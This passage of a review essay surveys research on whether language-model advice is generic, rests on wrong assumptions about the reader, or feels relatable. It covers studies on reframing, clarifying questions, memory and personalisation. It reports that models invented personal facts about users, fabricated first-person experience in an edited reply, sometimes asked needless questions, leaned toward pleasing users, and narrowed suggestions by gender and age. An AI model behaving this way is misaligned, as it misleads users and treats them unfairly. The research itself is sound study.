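The effective number of personas describes a whole batch of replies, so it can't show whether one reply is generic. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) introduced a score for individual replies. It was an earlier and smaller study of reframing on Mental Health America's website. In its example, a person loses a hackathon, a programming contest, and thinks "I'll never become a successful programmer." A specific reframe is "One hackathon doesn't define my failure as a programmer," while a generic one is "I'm going to succeed."

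The score relies on sentence embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The researchers compared the embedding of the reframe with the embedding of the person's situation and thought joined together. The usual formula for such a comparison is cosine similarity, where r is the list for the reframe and s is the list for what the person wrote:

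similarity = (r · s) / (|r| |s|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line adjusts for the overall size of the numbers, so identical texts always score 1. A higher score is supposed to mean a more specific reframe.

Sharma and colleagues compared the score with the judgements of mental health practitioners and found a correlation of 0.427, so the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in those judgements. It can pick up a tendency across many reframes but is not reliable for judging a single one.

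Readers tended to prefer specific reframes. In a month-long trial with 2,067 visitors, some people chose between reframes that GPT-3 had rewritten to be more or less specific. They picked highly specific ones 39.2% of the time and less specific ones 27.4% of the time. Other people each rated one reframe. The quarter of reframes with the highest specificity scores averaged 3.42 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.12 for the quarter with the lowest. This second result is harder to interpret because the researchers did not control how specific each reframe was. People whose problems were easy to be specific about may also have been easier to help.

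The score's main weakness is that a reply can do well by repeating what the person wrote. A "reframe" that copied the lost hackathon and the gloomy conclusion word for word would score a perfect 1 without offering any new thought. Repeating the person's words would probably also raise the score of "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best", a suggestion that troubled the researchers in the later field study, and of a list of pros and cons that opened with "You've been offered a job in another city and you're not sure whether to take it." A useful question about whether a partner could find work in the new city might score lower, because the original message never mentioned a partner.

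A more direct test is to change one fact in a message and see whether the advice changes. Choukhmane and colleagues did this by adding a line such as "I am a man" to prompts that had not mentioned gender. The model recommended putting less money in stocks when the added line identified the person as a woman. This shows that the advice was not identical for everyone, but the difference could reflect a stereotype instead of good tailoring, so someone still has to decide which facts should change the answer.

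Experts can also judge whether a reply is generic, though researchers may need to ask them about it specifically. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues had 54 clinicians rate replies to five fictitious patients without telling them whether a therapist or a model wrote each one. The patients had functional somatic disorder, which involves lasting physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and 3.85 for helpfulness, while the therapists scored 3.96 and 3.93.

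The clinicians' written comments differed more between the model and the therapists than their ratings did. They often described the model's replies as polished and empathetic but also generic, impersonal and "decoupled from the message they were responding to". They found the therapists' replies less tidy but more concrete and personal. None of the five rating questions asked whether a reply fitted the patient, so a reply that did and one that didn't could get the same scores.

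Lamm and colleagues suggest that the scales may have been too coarse to capture this, but also note that people may be more likely to comment when they have a complaint. Only 30 of the 54 clinicians wrote comments. The survey also asked clinicians to guess who had written each reply, and those who suspected a model wrote a reply may have been quicker to call it generic. If the comments are accurate, missing information is unlikely to explain why the model's replies were generic. The therapists worked from the same patient messages and treatment summary as the model, although they could also draw on experience of treating similar patients.

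### When general advice is good enough

General advice can be very useful when many people make the same mistake. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, a third of people owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Few asked about emergency savings, though many needed them, so a chatbot that answered only what people asked might have served them worse. Following the chatbot's advice would have moved most people closer to what economists recommend. Tim de Silva, one of the researchers, told Blumberg that AI "does very well on general principles".

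General principles are less reliable when someone's circumstances change. In the simulation, people who followed the model's advice cut their spending by about half when they lost their jobs, even though they had built up considerable savings. The model had told nearly everyone to prepare for an emergency but did not advise them to use their savings when one came. With the fuller prompt, spending fell less and recovered sooner.

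Sharma and colleagues (2023) suggest that a specific reframe may help more in the moment, but that a generic one could be effective for recurring thoughts, which often stem from a deeper belief. Someone who thinks "I'm not good enough" after an exam, and again after a date, may benefit more from a reframe that fits both occasions than from one about the exam.

The researchers did not test this idea, and they could not have measured whether a reframe helped the next time because their tool did not link a person's visits. One of their results is slight evidence against the idea. Readers rated specific reframes as more memorable than generic ones (3.70 versus 3.48 out of 5), and a person has to remember a reframe for it to help later. But readers gave those ratings during the same visit, and the researchers did not check what they remembered later.

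## How wrong assumptions about the reader arise

When a message leaves out a fact that would change the advice, a model can give a general answer, guess the fact, or ask for it. Guessing can be reasonable, but it makes the advice assumptive even when the guess is right, as it was for the single graduate with the rented room.

Suppose the people who ask about a job in another city are of two types. Type A has nobody to support, and type B has a family. A message comes from type A with probability p. A general answer, such as a list of pros and cons, is worth 4 points to anyone. Advice written for type A is worth 9 points to type A but −6 to type B, who might sell a house because of it. On average, guessing that the reader is type A is worth

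9p − 6(1 − p) = 15p − 6

Guessing that the reader is type A scores higher than the general answer, which scores 4, when more than two-thirds of readers are type A. If 70% are type A, guessing scores 4.5 but harms the other 30%.

Now suppose the model replies with a question about whether anyone depends on the reader's income. Answering takes the reader 1 point of effort, and the model can then give either type advice worth 9, for a net value of 8 to both types.

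| Reply | Worth to type A | Worth to type B | Average if 70% are type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advice for type A | 9 | −6 | 4.5 |
| Question, then advice to match | 8 | 8 | 8 |

*Value of Information* (2026) applies a general rule for this choice, which comes from decision theory:

net value of a question = expected value after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking

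A model that follows the rule asks the question with the highest net value and stops when no question has a net value above zero. In the example, the net value is 9 − 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, so the model should ask.

The result depends on how much harm a mistake does. If advice for type A were still worth 7 points to type B, guessing would score 8.4 and beat asking, which fits OpenAI's ruling on the Rochester question. Guessing would also score higher if more than about 93% of readers were type A. But the rule can undervalue a question that mainly helps the model ask a better one next, a point that *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) takes from earlier research.

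The calculation also needs a value for p, which a model can estimate only roughly from what its training indicates about who tends to ask such things. If the true share of type A is 60%, guessing is worth only 3 points. A model that assumes 70% would guess anyway and do worse than if it had given a list of pros and cons.

### Who loses when a model guesses

The 30% of readers whom the guess harms are the people whose lives are less typical, so the next guess may well harm them too. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which people's preferences come in clusters. In one example, some visitors to a city mostly like museums and others mostly like restaurants.

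To illustrate the model, suppose a plan involves ten choices, 70% of visitors are museum people and the rest are restaurant people, and each visitor has a 10% chance of departing from type on any given choice. A visitor gains a point for each choice the plan gets right and loses a point for each question the planner asks. If the planner asks nothing and assumes museums throughout, museum people average 9 points and restaurant people average 1, for an overall average of 6.6.

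If the planner asks about one choice and infers the rest from the answer, both groups average about 7.4. Restaurant people gain more than six points, while museum people lose about one and a half because they have to answer a question and the planner sometimes misreads an unusual answer. The planner can infer this much from one answer because preferences are correlated. Similarly, learning that a reader has a child in school gives some information about the reader's housing, savings and freedom to move back.

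Asking isn't always best in this model. If 95% of visitors were museum people, a visitor who chose a restaurant would still more likely be an untypical museum person than a restaurant person, so asking one question wouldn't change the plan. Park and colleagues also assume that the planner knows exactly how preferences are distributed, which no chatbot does.

### Why a rater may mark a question down

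In preference training, raters often compare single replies. A clarifying question on its own takes the reader some effort and hasn't yet helped them, so in the job example it is worth −1. Every rater would prefer the general answer to it. If raters judge replies against their own circumstances, advice for type A would win the votes of all the type A raters, or 70% of the total.

Showing raters the whole conversation would solve only part of the problem. Everyone would then prefer a clarifying question to the general answer, 8 points to 4. But type A raters get 9 points from a correct guess and 8 from answering a question first, so 70% would still vote for the guess. Votes show which reply each rater prefers, but not how much harm the other reply would do.

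*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a way to collect votes that takes later turns into account. Raters answered each clarifying question according to what they thought the original query meant, read the reply that followed, and judged whether it was the answer they wanted. Ties between a question and a direct answer went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

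Under this tie rule, a type A rater in the job example would still choose the guess. But the researchers also kept every rater's judgement, so they could see whether a reply worked for people who understood the query differently. By that measure, the question works for everyone in the example, while the guess works for 70%.

*Knowing but Not Showing* suggests that preference training makes models ask fewer questions, because raters reward replies that look helpful and models learn not to show uncertainty. But the study tested only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of their development. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training, as Kumar and colleagues did for reassurance.

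Training can also teach a model to ask instead of assuming. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to value clarification, and the agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. A high rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that questioned every instruction would score 100%. The paper therefore also measured how often the agent was right about whether a question was needed, across vague and clear instructions, and it was right 84% of the time. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably on this measure.

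### How often models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, like "Who played Annie?", since several films have that character. Most models recognised about 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

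These figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition was a tendency to use that label. The researchers had told the models to answer, which would make them less likely to ask. A wrong guess about which film someone means does little harm, so answering without asking may often have been the right choice.

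More recent models still tend to guess. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, systems that search for sources and write a long report. They first looked at what real users leave out, using two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers. These users reworded a question after seeing the answer 203 times, and in 176 of those cases they added information, most often about the time, place or group of people the question concerned.

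Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions, for example by replacing the name of a class of drugs with "pain relievers". The agents' reports on the vaguer questions met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before. A report can therefore rest on a wrong guess about what the reader wants and still have accurate citations. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor the documents found so far, presumably because the model was filling the gap from its training.

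The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, quality fell further in these runs than in runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing a gap. This is weak evidence against the idea that stating an assumption makes a guess safer. But the agents may have noticed mainly the worst gaps. The study also scored only their first reports, so it couldn't show whether a reader would have spotted the assumption and corrected it.

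*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that carry out tasks on a computer, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rewrote 74 tasks in their own words, and the models could ask them up to five questions per task. The models met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the users' versions. They did worst on requests from simulated older adults with less education, meeting 40% of the requirements.

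The models asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned something the user had left out. Neither requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile was enough to make up the loss. Missing facts were only part of the problem. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, a model acted on a requirement the user had raised but got it wrong. The tasks were actions such as booking a stay or sending an email, so the results may not apply to advice.

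Models can also ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, used a model as a judge and found that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31% of such trials. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions on programming tasks often stopped helping or made the results worse, partly because the answers contained irrelevant material. The researchers trained a model to ask questions that mattered to the task and that the user could probably answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

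Studies of how often models ask questions are hard to compare because some tell the models to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) told models that a task might be missing critical information and that they should ask for it, whereas Wen and colleagues gave no such hint.

A question can also contain an assumption. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, had mental health professionals review conversations between 19 young adults and a GPT-4 chatbot that used questions to guide them through cognitive restructuring. The professionals found leading questions and places where the chatbot had misunderstood how the person felt. "What makes you afraid of moving?" is easier to answer than "How do you feel about moving?", but it assumes the person is afraid, when how they feel is the most important thing to find out.

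### Memory as a source of false assumptions

Some products save notes about a user and give them to the model in later conversations, a feature usually called memory. Litvak and Liu found that memory made models invent more personal details, even though it also supplies some of the missing facts and so ought to reduce wrong guesses.

The researchers wrote 30 requests for advice and profiles of 10 fictional people aged 22 to 67, including their health, debts, dependants and fears. Five models then answered as each person's adviser. GPT-5.2 judged the replies using the full profile and the researchers' lists of facts that could improve or reverse the advice. The models giving advice were given little or none of this information.

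Each model answered under four prompts. A plain prompt asked for thoughtful advice. A memory prompt added a short summary of the person and told the model to use it. The third prompt listed six kinds of facts about the person (body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life), each marked "unknown", and the fourth combined this list with the summary. The table gives the range across the five models.

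| Prompt | Replies with an invented personal fact | Replies with harmful advice | Missing facts mentioned per reply | Usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0–1.0% | 4.7–19.0% | 1.8–2.6 | 2.95–3.30 |
| Memory | 3.7–11.7% | 2.0–13.0% | 1.1–2.2 | 3.15–3.94 |
| List of unknowns | 0–0.3% | 1.0–10.3% | 3.5–5.8 | 2.65–3.28 |
| List and memory | 1.7–4.0% | 0.7–9.0% | 2.9–4.2 | 2.87–3.86 |

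An invented fact here is a concrete statement about the person that contradicts the profile or the question, or that the model had no basis for inferring. Every model invented more facts with memory than without, and mentioned fewer of the facts it still lacked. Addressing someone personally creates more opportunities for error, and the memory prompt's instruction to personalise may have encouraged models to say more than they could support.

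Memory also made the advice from all five models more useful and less often harmful. A developer would have good reason to choose the memory prompt over the plain one, even with the invented facts.

Sometimes a model with memory was given the important fact but failed to act on it. In one test, the summary described Amara, a 28-year-old with occasional chest tightness. When she asked how to start training for a marathon, Claude Sonnet 4 enthusiastically recommended it as a way to relieve stress. After the list of unknowns was added to the same summary, the model raised the chest symptom and her budget before recommending a plan. In another test, a 67-year-old who had survived prostate cancer wanted help with a letter refusing all further vaccines. With memory alone, the model mentioned the cancer but still wrote the letter. When it also had the list, it withheld the letter and asked whether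 his cancer specialist had given an opinion.

The list reduced harmful advice for every model, with or without memory. When the models had memory, it also made their first replies less useful, by 0.09 to 0.28 points, because more of those replies were clarifying questions.

To test whether the questions improved later replies, Litvak and Liu had another model look up the answers in the profiles and add them to the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 then answered the original request again. Usefulness rose from 3.24 to 3.51 with the list alone and from 3.57 to 3.67 with the list and memory together, but fell from 3.72 to 3.61 with memory alone. On the second reply, the list and memory together scored only 0.06 points higher than memory alone, and still slightly lower than the first reply with memory alone.

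The fall in usefulness after the model got more information may be a result of the scoring. The judge rated each reply against what the model had been told, so the standard rose as the model learned more. The model also made new mistakes when it had more facts. With the list alone, the share of replies containing an invented fact rose from zero to 2.3% once the model had its answers.

### How far to trust the result about the list

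It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from listing kinds of unknown facts, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The prompt with the list also told models to name what they didn't know, ask whether it mattered and consider the person's long-term wellbeing, while the plain prompt gave none of these instructions.

In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, Litvak and Liu replaced the six headings with meaningless labels such as "SLOT_1". The model still mentioned 5.64 missing facts per reply, compared with 5.84 with the proper headings and 2.56 with the plain prompt. So the instructions, or the presence of blanks, probably caused most of the increase. Harmful advice was rarest with the full list, at 0.3%, compared with 1.7% with the meaningless labels, but that is a difference of only about four replies in 300.

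The scoring may also favour the list, because the prompt told models to look for missing facts and the judge gave credit for raising those that could reverse the advice. That credit seems reasonable, since a good adviser would raise the chest symptom.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged invented facts in 8.4–11.0% of replies to the plain prompt and 11.7–19.3% of replies with memory. With both judges, memory increased the rate in all five models, so the increase is fairly secure, but the near-zero rate for the plain prompt is not. Two people checked some of GPT-5.2's other scores and agreed with 97% of them, but they didn't check its scores for invented facts or harm.

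The people in the study were also fictional, and their answers came from a complete profile. A real user may not know whether a symptom matters, may not want to discuss it with a chatbot, or may give up after the second question. Most of the models are no longer new. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025.

### True facts that lead to wrong assumptions

Even when a model's facts about the user are all true, it can wrongly assume that they matter to the question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* calls one resulting fault irrelevant personalisation, which means bringing personal details into an answer that doesn't need them.

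The researchers describe three forms. Sometimes a model adds a detail about the user as decoration. When a retired police officer asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly, then said it shows a country's economic health much as crime statistics show a city's safety. Sometimes the model turns the whole answer into personal advice, as in the reply about liquidity and the user's inheritance. That reply also opened with condolences for a grandparent's death, which the model had inferred from the inheritance. Sometimes the model answers properly, then adds support the user didn't request. A student who wanted a plain explanation of a balance sheet also got a note about new parenthood, lost sleep and counselling services.

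The study scored 13 models from 0 to 100, where 100 means no needless personal detail. When a user profile was always in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. When the models had only saved conversations to draw on, they all scored above 84.

The saved conversations probably did less harm because a separate step first decided, from the question alone, whether to look anything up. Litvak and Liu's memory summary was always in the prompt, so it was more like the profile in this study. This suggests much of the trouble comes from giving a model personal facts whether or not the question requires them. Telling models to consider whether the facts were necessary before answering also worked well here. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0 when both a profile and saved conversations were available.

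Readers may not mind irrelevant details very much. Raters gave answers written without personal information an average usefulness score of 3.1 out of 5, and those written with a profile 3.4. But the raters were not the people in the profiles. A grieving widower, for example, might mind condolences in a reply about economics.

A profile can do more harm when the user does want advice, because the model may use it to decide what someone like that could do. The researchers collected the options that models suggested to 50 different people for each of 100 questions, and had a model judge which options would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of a person's useful options without a profile and 34.2% with one.

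In advice about earning extra income, young people were more likely to see online surveys and small digital tasks, and women were more likely to see crafts and photography. People in poor health were less likely to see consulting, though it might suit someone with a physical illness very well. This pattern resembles the gender difference in the investment advice that Choukhmane and colleagues collected.

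A shorter list is sometimes better, because leaving things out is part of tailoring. The researchers also compared dozens of options across many personal characteristics for this one question, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. The pattern is still a concern because readers can't see it. A woman who reads a list of craft businesses can't tell that the model would have included consulting in a man's list. Asking models to reconsider whether they needed the profile helped much less here than it did with irrelevant details. GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options, for example, rose from 39.1% to 45.4%.

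### Assumptions that users bring with them

Some wrong assumptions come from the user. In one of Litvak and Liu's test requests, the user writes, "I've been really tired lately. I'm sure it's just stress," and asks for ways to get more energy. Advice about sleep and exercise wouldn't strictly be assumptive, since the user mentioned stress, but it would be just as wrong if the cause were anaemia.

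Models often don't challenge such beliefs. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) gave reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, questions that assumed false claims about health, science and general knowledge. The models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and were only 2–11% more accurate than models without this step. The results also depended on how strongly the user expressed the belief. A model can compare a claim about science with what it learned in training, but it can't check "it's just stress" this way, so asking about other symptoms may be the only way to find the mistake.

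Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, examine an assumption about the model itself. They imagine a man, Jason, who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, quarrelled with his sister-in-law about it, and asks a chatbot who was wrong. They argue that by asking, Jason assumes a chatbot can make moral judgements, which in their view requires values formed over a human life.

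They generated 690 requests like this and gave them to four models. None of the replies refused or corrected the assumption. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, while the other three more often discussed the situation without saying who was wrong. Whether the models should have objected depends on a philosophical claim that many people would dispute. Someone who thinks a chatbot can judge a quarrel would see nothing to correct.

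The replies also included guesses about what other people in the story had felt or intended, such as "They didn't mean to hurt you". Ayad and Mitra counted words such as "think" and "know", and found more than five of them in 68% of replies from Llama 3.3 70B but only 18% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. This is a crude measure, since a reply can use such words without guessing at anything. But any claim in a reply about what the sister-in-law meant is based only on Jason's side of the quarrel.

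## Why readers fail to relate to advice

Advice can be specific and make no wrong guesses but still seem meant for someone else, as with the reply that called a daughter "the dependant". Researchers have to ask readers whether the advice seems meant for them, and the wording of the question affects the results.

### What "relatable" has meant

In the Mental Health America field study, Sharma and colleagues defined relatability as belief in the reframe. It averaged 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for helpfulness. Asking about belief mainly tests whether a reframe is plausible, which fits the team's 2023 finding that people related more to better-reasoned reframes. But people can believe a reframe without feeling understood. For example, someone whose father has just died may believe that grief eases with time and still feel misunderstood by the person who says so.

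Other studies have asked more directly about feeling understood. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked whether a reply made people feel validated, cared for and connected to the responder. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, split empathy into three statements: that the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, to have had similar emotions or experiences, and to be motivated to respond with empathy. A reply could do well on detecting emotion and badly on similar experience.

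People interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) felt that a chatbot understood them when its response went beyond repeating their words. They could feel understood even while doubting that it cared about them. If most readers respond this way, the similarity score for specific reframes poorly predicts whether they will feel understood.

### Trials of three possible causes

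Advice may fail to fit a reader's life, feelings or way of speaking. Sharma and colleagues ran randomised trials relevant to each problem. In each trial, half the people got the change being tested and half did not.

| Change | People | Helpfulness, with and without | Relatability, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the situation | 1,636 | 3.31 and 3.22 | No significant difference |
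| Asking about the emotion | 4,016 | No significant difference | 3.72 and 3.87 |
| Simpler, more casual wording, ages 13–14 | 148 | 3.17 and 2.77 | 4.04 and 3.72 |
| The same, ages 15–17 | 174 | 3.19 and 2.76 | No significant difference |
| The same, adults | 760 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When people described the situation behind a thought, GPT-3 used the description in its suggestions. The researchers think this made the suggestions more realistic and made them rely less on assumptions. People found their reframes slightly more helpful as a result, but did not believe them any more strongly.

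The paper gives two p-values for the gain in helpfulness, 0.0192 in the text and 0.0104 in a chart. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The text also gives 0.0192 for a different trial, so one of the figures may be a copying error.

Asking people about their emotions made them relate less to their reframes, although GPT-3 never received the answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who had just named an emotion expected the suggestions to address it and were disappointed. Or naming the emotion may have made people dwell on it. People who began with an emotion stronger than 7 out of 10 believed their reframes less than others did (3.65 versus 3.98), so intensifying the emotion might have had the same effect. A trial that passed the emotion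 to the model could help separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run one.

The paper's discussion describes this result as a fall in helpfulness, but the results section and the chart both report a fall in relatability, which is more likely to be right. Some people liked being asked, and one wrote that describing feelings "allows for a more relatable reframe". Neither the question about emotions nor the one about the situation made people less likely to finish the exercise.

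In the wording trial, GPT-3 rewrote its suggestions to be more casual and simple enough for a child of about ten to understand. For example, "I'm still valuable and capable of doing great things" became "I'm still awesome and can do awesome things." The researchers tried this because people under 18 wrote their own thoughts and reframes in the simplest language. The rewritten sentence is as generic as the original, so wording may affect whether young people relate to advice even when the content stays the same. The trial can't separate the effect of simpler wording from that of more casual wording.

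Participants aged 15–17 gave the lowest relatability ratings of any age group, and the new wording did not significantly raise them, although this group found the reframes more helpful. Adults' ratings did not change significantly either, and some adults said they would prefer less casual language. The trial included 760 adults, enough to almost certainly detect a gain as large as the one among 13- and 14-year-olds.

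### How secure the trial results are

A rough check is to compare each difference with its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. For two groups of n people each, this is

standard error = s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Sharma and colleagues do not give s for each trial, but in their main sample it was 1.17 for relatability and 1.35 for helpfulness.

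If ratings varied as much in the emotion trial as in the main sample, its standard error was about 0.037. The fall of 0.15 was four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the situation trial, the gain of 0.09 in helpfulness was about 1.3 times its standard error, which would give a p-value of around 0.18. The gain of 0.32 in relatability among 13- and 14-year-olds was 1.7 times its standard error, which would give a p-value of about 0.10, but the paper reports 0.0161. Both results are weaker than they look unless ratings varied much less in these two trials than in the main sample.

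People who asked the tool for suggestions more relatable to their situation reported no significant difference in any outcome, including relatability. Those who asked for next steps did better on all five outcomes the researchers measured. But people chose these options themselves, and those who asked for something more relatable may have started with worse suggestions.

### Who related least

Sharma and colleagues also compared people by age and by the kind of problem they wrote about.

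| Group | People | Relatability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in this analysis | – | 3.72 |
| Hopelessness | 70 | 3.41 |
| Loneliness | 146 | 3.43 |
| Work | 258 | 3.89 |
| Parenting | 36 | 4.19 |
| Ages 13–14 | 146 | 3.64 |
| Ages 15–17 | 149 | 3.50 |

People aged 17 or under averaged 3.54. The 12 people who wrote about trauma averaged 3.33, lower than people who felt hopeless or lonely, but 12 is too few to conclude much from.

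The low score for hopelessness may reflect the question as much as the suggestions. The study defined hopelessness as feeling that things will never get better. People who feel that way will struggle to say they believe a hopeful sentence, even if it describes their lives well.

In one of the paper's examples, a person expects to be alone for life because their friends are starting relationships, and one of the tool's suggestions is to focus on "developing meaningful relationships with people". A lonely person may hear that as a description of the problem. It could be the kind of suggestion that users called "superficial" or "hard to relate to". One user wrote that complex problems "need more precise results". People worried about unfinished tasks often wanted more concrete actions than the tool offered.

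These comparisons are less secure than those in a randomised trial. The researchers compared 16 kinds of problem and 25 demographic groups on five outcomes, making 205 comparisons. About 10 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no group really differed, and the researchers mention no correction for this. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which for relatability across the 16 kinds of problem gives 0.05/16, or 0.0031. The p-value for loneliness (0.0031) is right at this threshold, and the one for hopelessness (0.0200) is well above it.

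Lonely people also rated the advice clearly lower for helpfulness and memorability, which makes the result more believable, though one person's ratings tend to be correlated. The groups overlap, so if many of the lonely people were teenagers, for example, the differences by age and by loneliness could be the same difference. A model sorted people by kind of problem with 73% accuracy, so some of those counted as lonely had probably written about something else. Such errors usually make real differences look smaller.

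### Why outsiders may rate the same advice highly

People who give advice for a living often like what models write. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and gathered four replies to each: the top-rated comment, another popular comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They had 161 people with jobs such as teacher, fitness trainer or human resources officer rate the replies without knowing who wrote them.

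Both models scored higher than the Reddit comments on effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness, fit to the person's situation, and whether the rater would seek advice from the same source again. They also scored higher on one criticism, that the reply seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on objective guidance. In a small follow-up with 20 newer posts, three of the researchers rated fit to the person's situation at an average of 5.92 out of 7 for GPT-4o and 5.00 for the top comments. For pleasing over objectivity, GPT-4o averaged 5.03 and the top comments 3.45.

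These ratings are compatible with the complaints from Mental Health America's users, because the raters had not written the posts. They could see whether a reply mentioned the poster's circumstances, but not whether the poster would relate to it. One poster was 31, unemployed and physically fit, and said he didn't really have any friends. The top comment suggested becoming a fitness instructor. GPT-4o gave five steps, one of which also mentioned personal training. Another was to get back in touch with old friends or family, which a man who says people are fed up with him may find hard to imagine doing. An outsider could easily see GPT-4o's longer reply as more thorough.

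The models may also have sounded more natural than usual, because Kumar, Zhang and colleagues told them to write like Reddit users and to avoid phrases such as "I hear you" that presume to know how the person feels.

The researchers separately asked 148 undergraduates to imagine taking a personal problem to a chatbot and to pick from a list the qualities that mattered most. Students wanted goal-focused guidance, reliability and advice that adapted to their needs from a chatbot that acted as a coach. They wanted warmth, humour, a human touch and help understanding their emotions from one that acted as a friend. They valued listening and validation in both. Most would rather have talked to the friend or an ordinary chatbot than the coach, so professionals could rate a well-organised plan highly and many students could still find it off-putting.

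Lived experience may make advice easier to relate to, since a person who has been through something similar knows which details matter. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues mention it as a strength of human advice and a reason to combine human and model advice, but they don't report that their participants asked for it. In a second study, they had GPT-5 edit Reddit users' comments and GPT-4o's replies, with or without guidance based on the earlier raters' feedback. A new group of 49 raters most often preferred the Reddit comments edited without this guidance as the best replies overall. For long-term benefit, they preferred the GPT-4o replies edited without it.

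This method can lead a model to invent personal experience, as one published example shows. A Reddit user had recommended a slow cooker and a rice cooker to someone with too much to do, and admitted to having no idea how people fit everything in. GPT-5's version kept the cookers but added a list of tips headed "What helps me", including a weekly review and five minutes of piano scales after dinner. A reader might relate to these tips because they seem to come from someone who has tried them, but the user had mentioned none of them.

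### Whether an AI label changes how the same words feel

Readers may also relate less to advice if they know that a model wrote it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same text with different author labels.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people medical advice that ChatGPT had drafted and a doctor had revised. Each person was told that the advice came from a doctor, an AI, or both. People who were told that an AI was involved rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, than people who were told it came from a doctor alone, but just as easy to understand. Saying that a doctor was also involved made no difference.

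Reis and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to overlook what is unique about them, a belief known as uniqueness neglect. If so, an AI label could make tailored advice seem generic. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their participants read advice to imaginary patients.

Two more recent experiments found that labelling advice as AI-written had a less consistent effect. Festor and colleagues used advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled it as human or AI regardless of who wrote it. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect. In the second, with 500 people and a more prominent label, advice labelled as AI scored lower for overall quality (3.60 versus 3.91) and for whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences (3.08 versus 3.41). The lower second score isn't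 surprising, because people who think the author is a machine have good reason to doubt that it has had similar emotions or experiences, however the advice makes them feel.

Festor and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence of a bias against AI labels, but their results may understate the bias. They counted only p-values below 0.01 as significant, and several of their results fell between 0.01 and 0.05. In the first experiment, texts labeled as AI also scored lower on average than texts labeled as human on all four measures, whether a human or GPT-4 had written them. Nearly a third of the original participants in that experiment had failed a question about their instructions, which suggests that the label was easy to miss.

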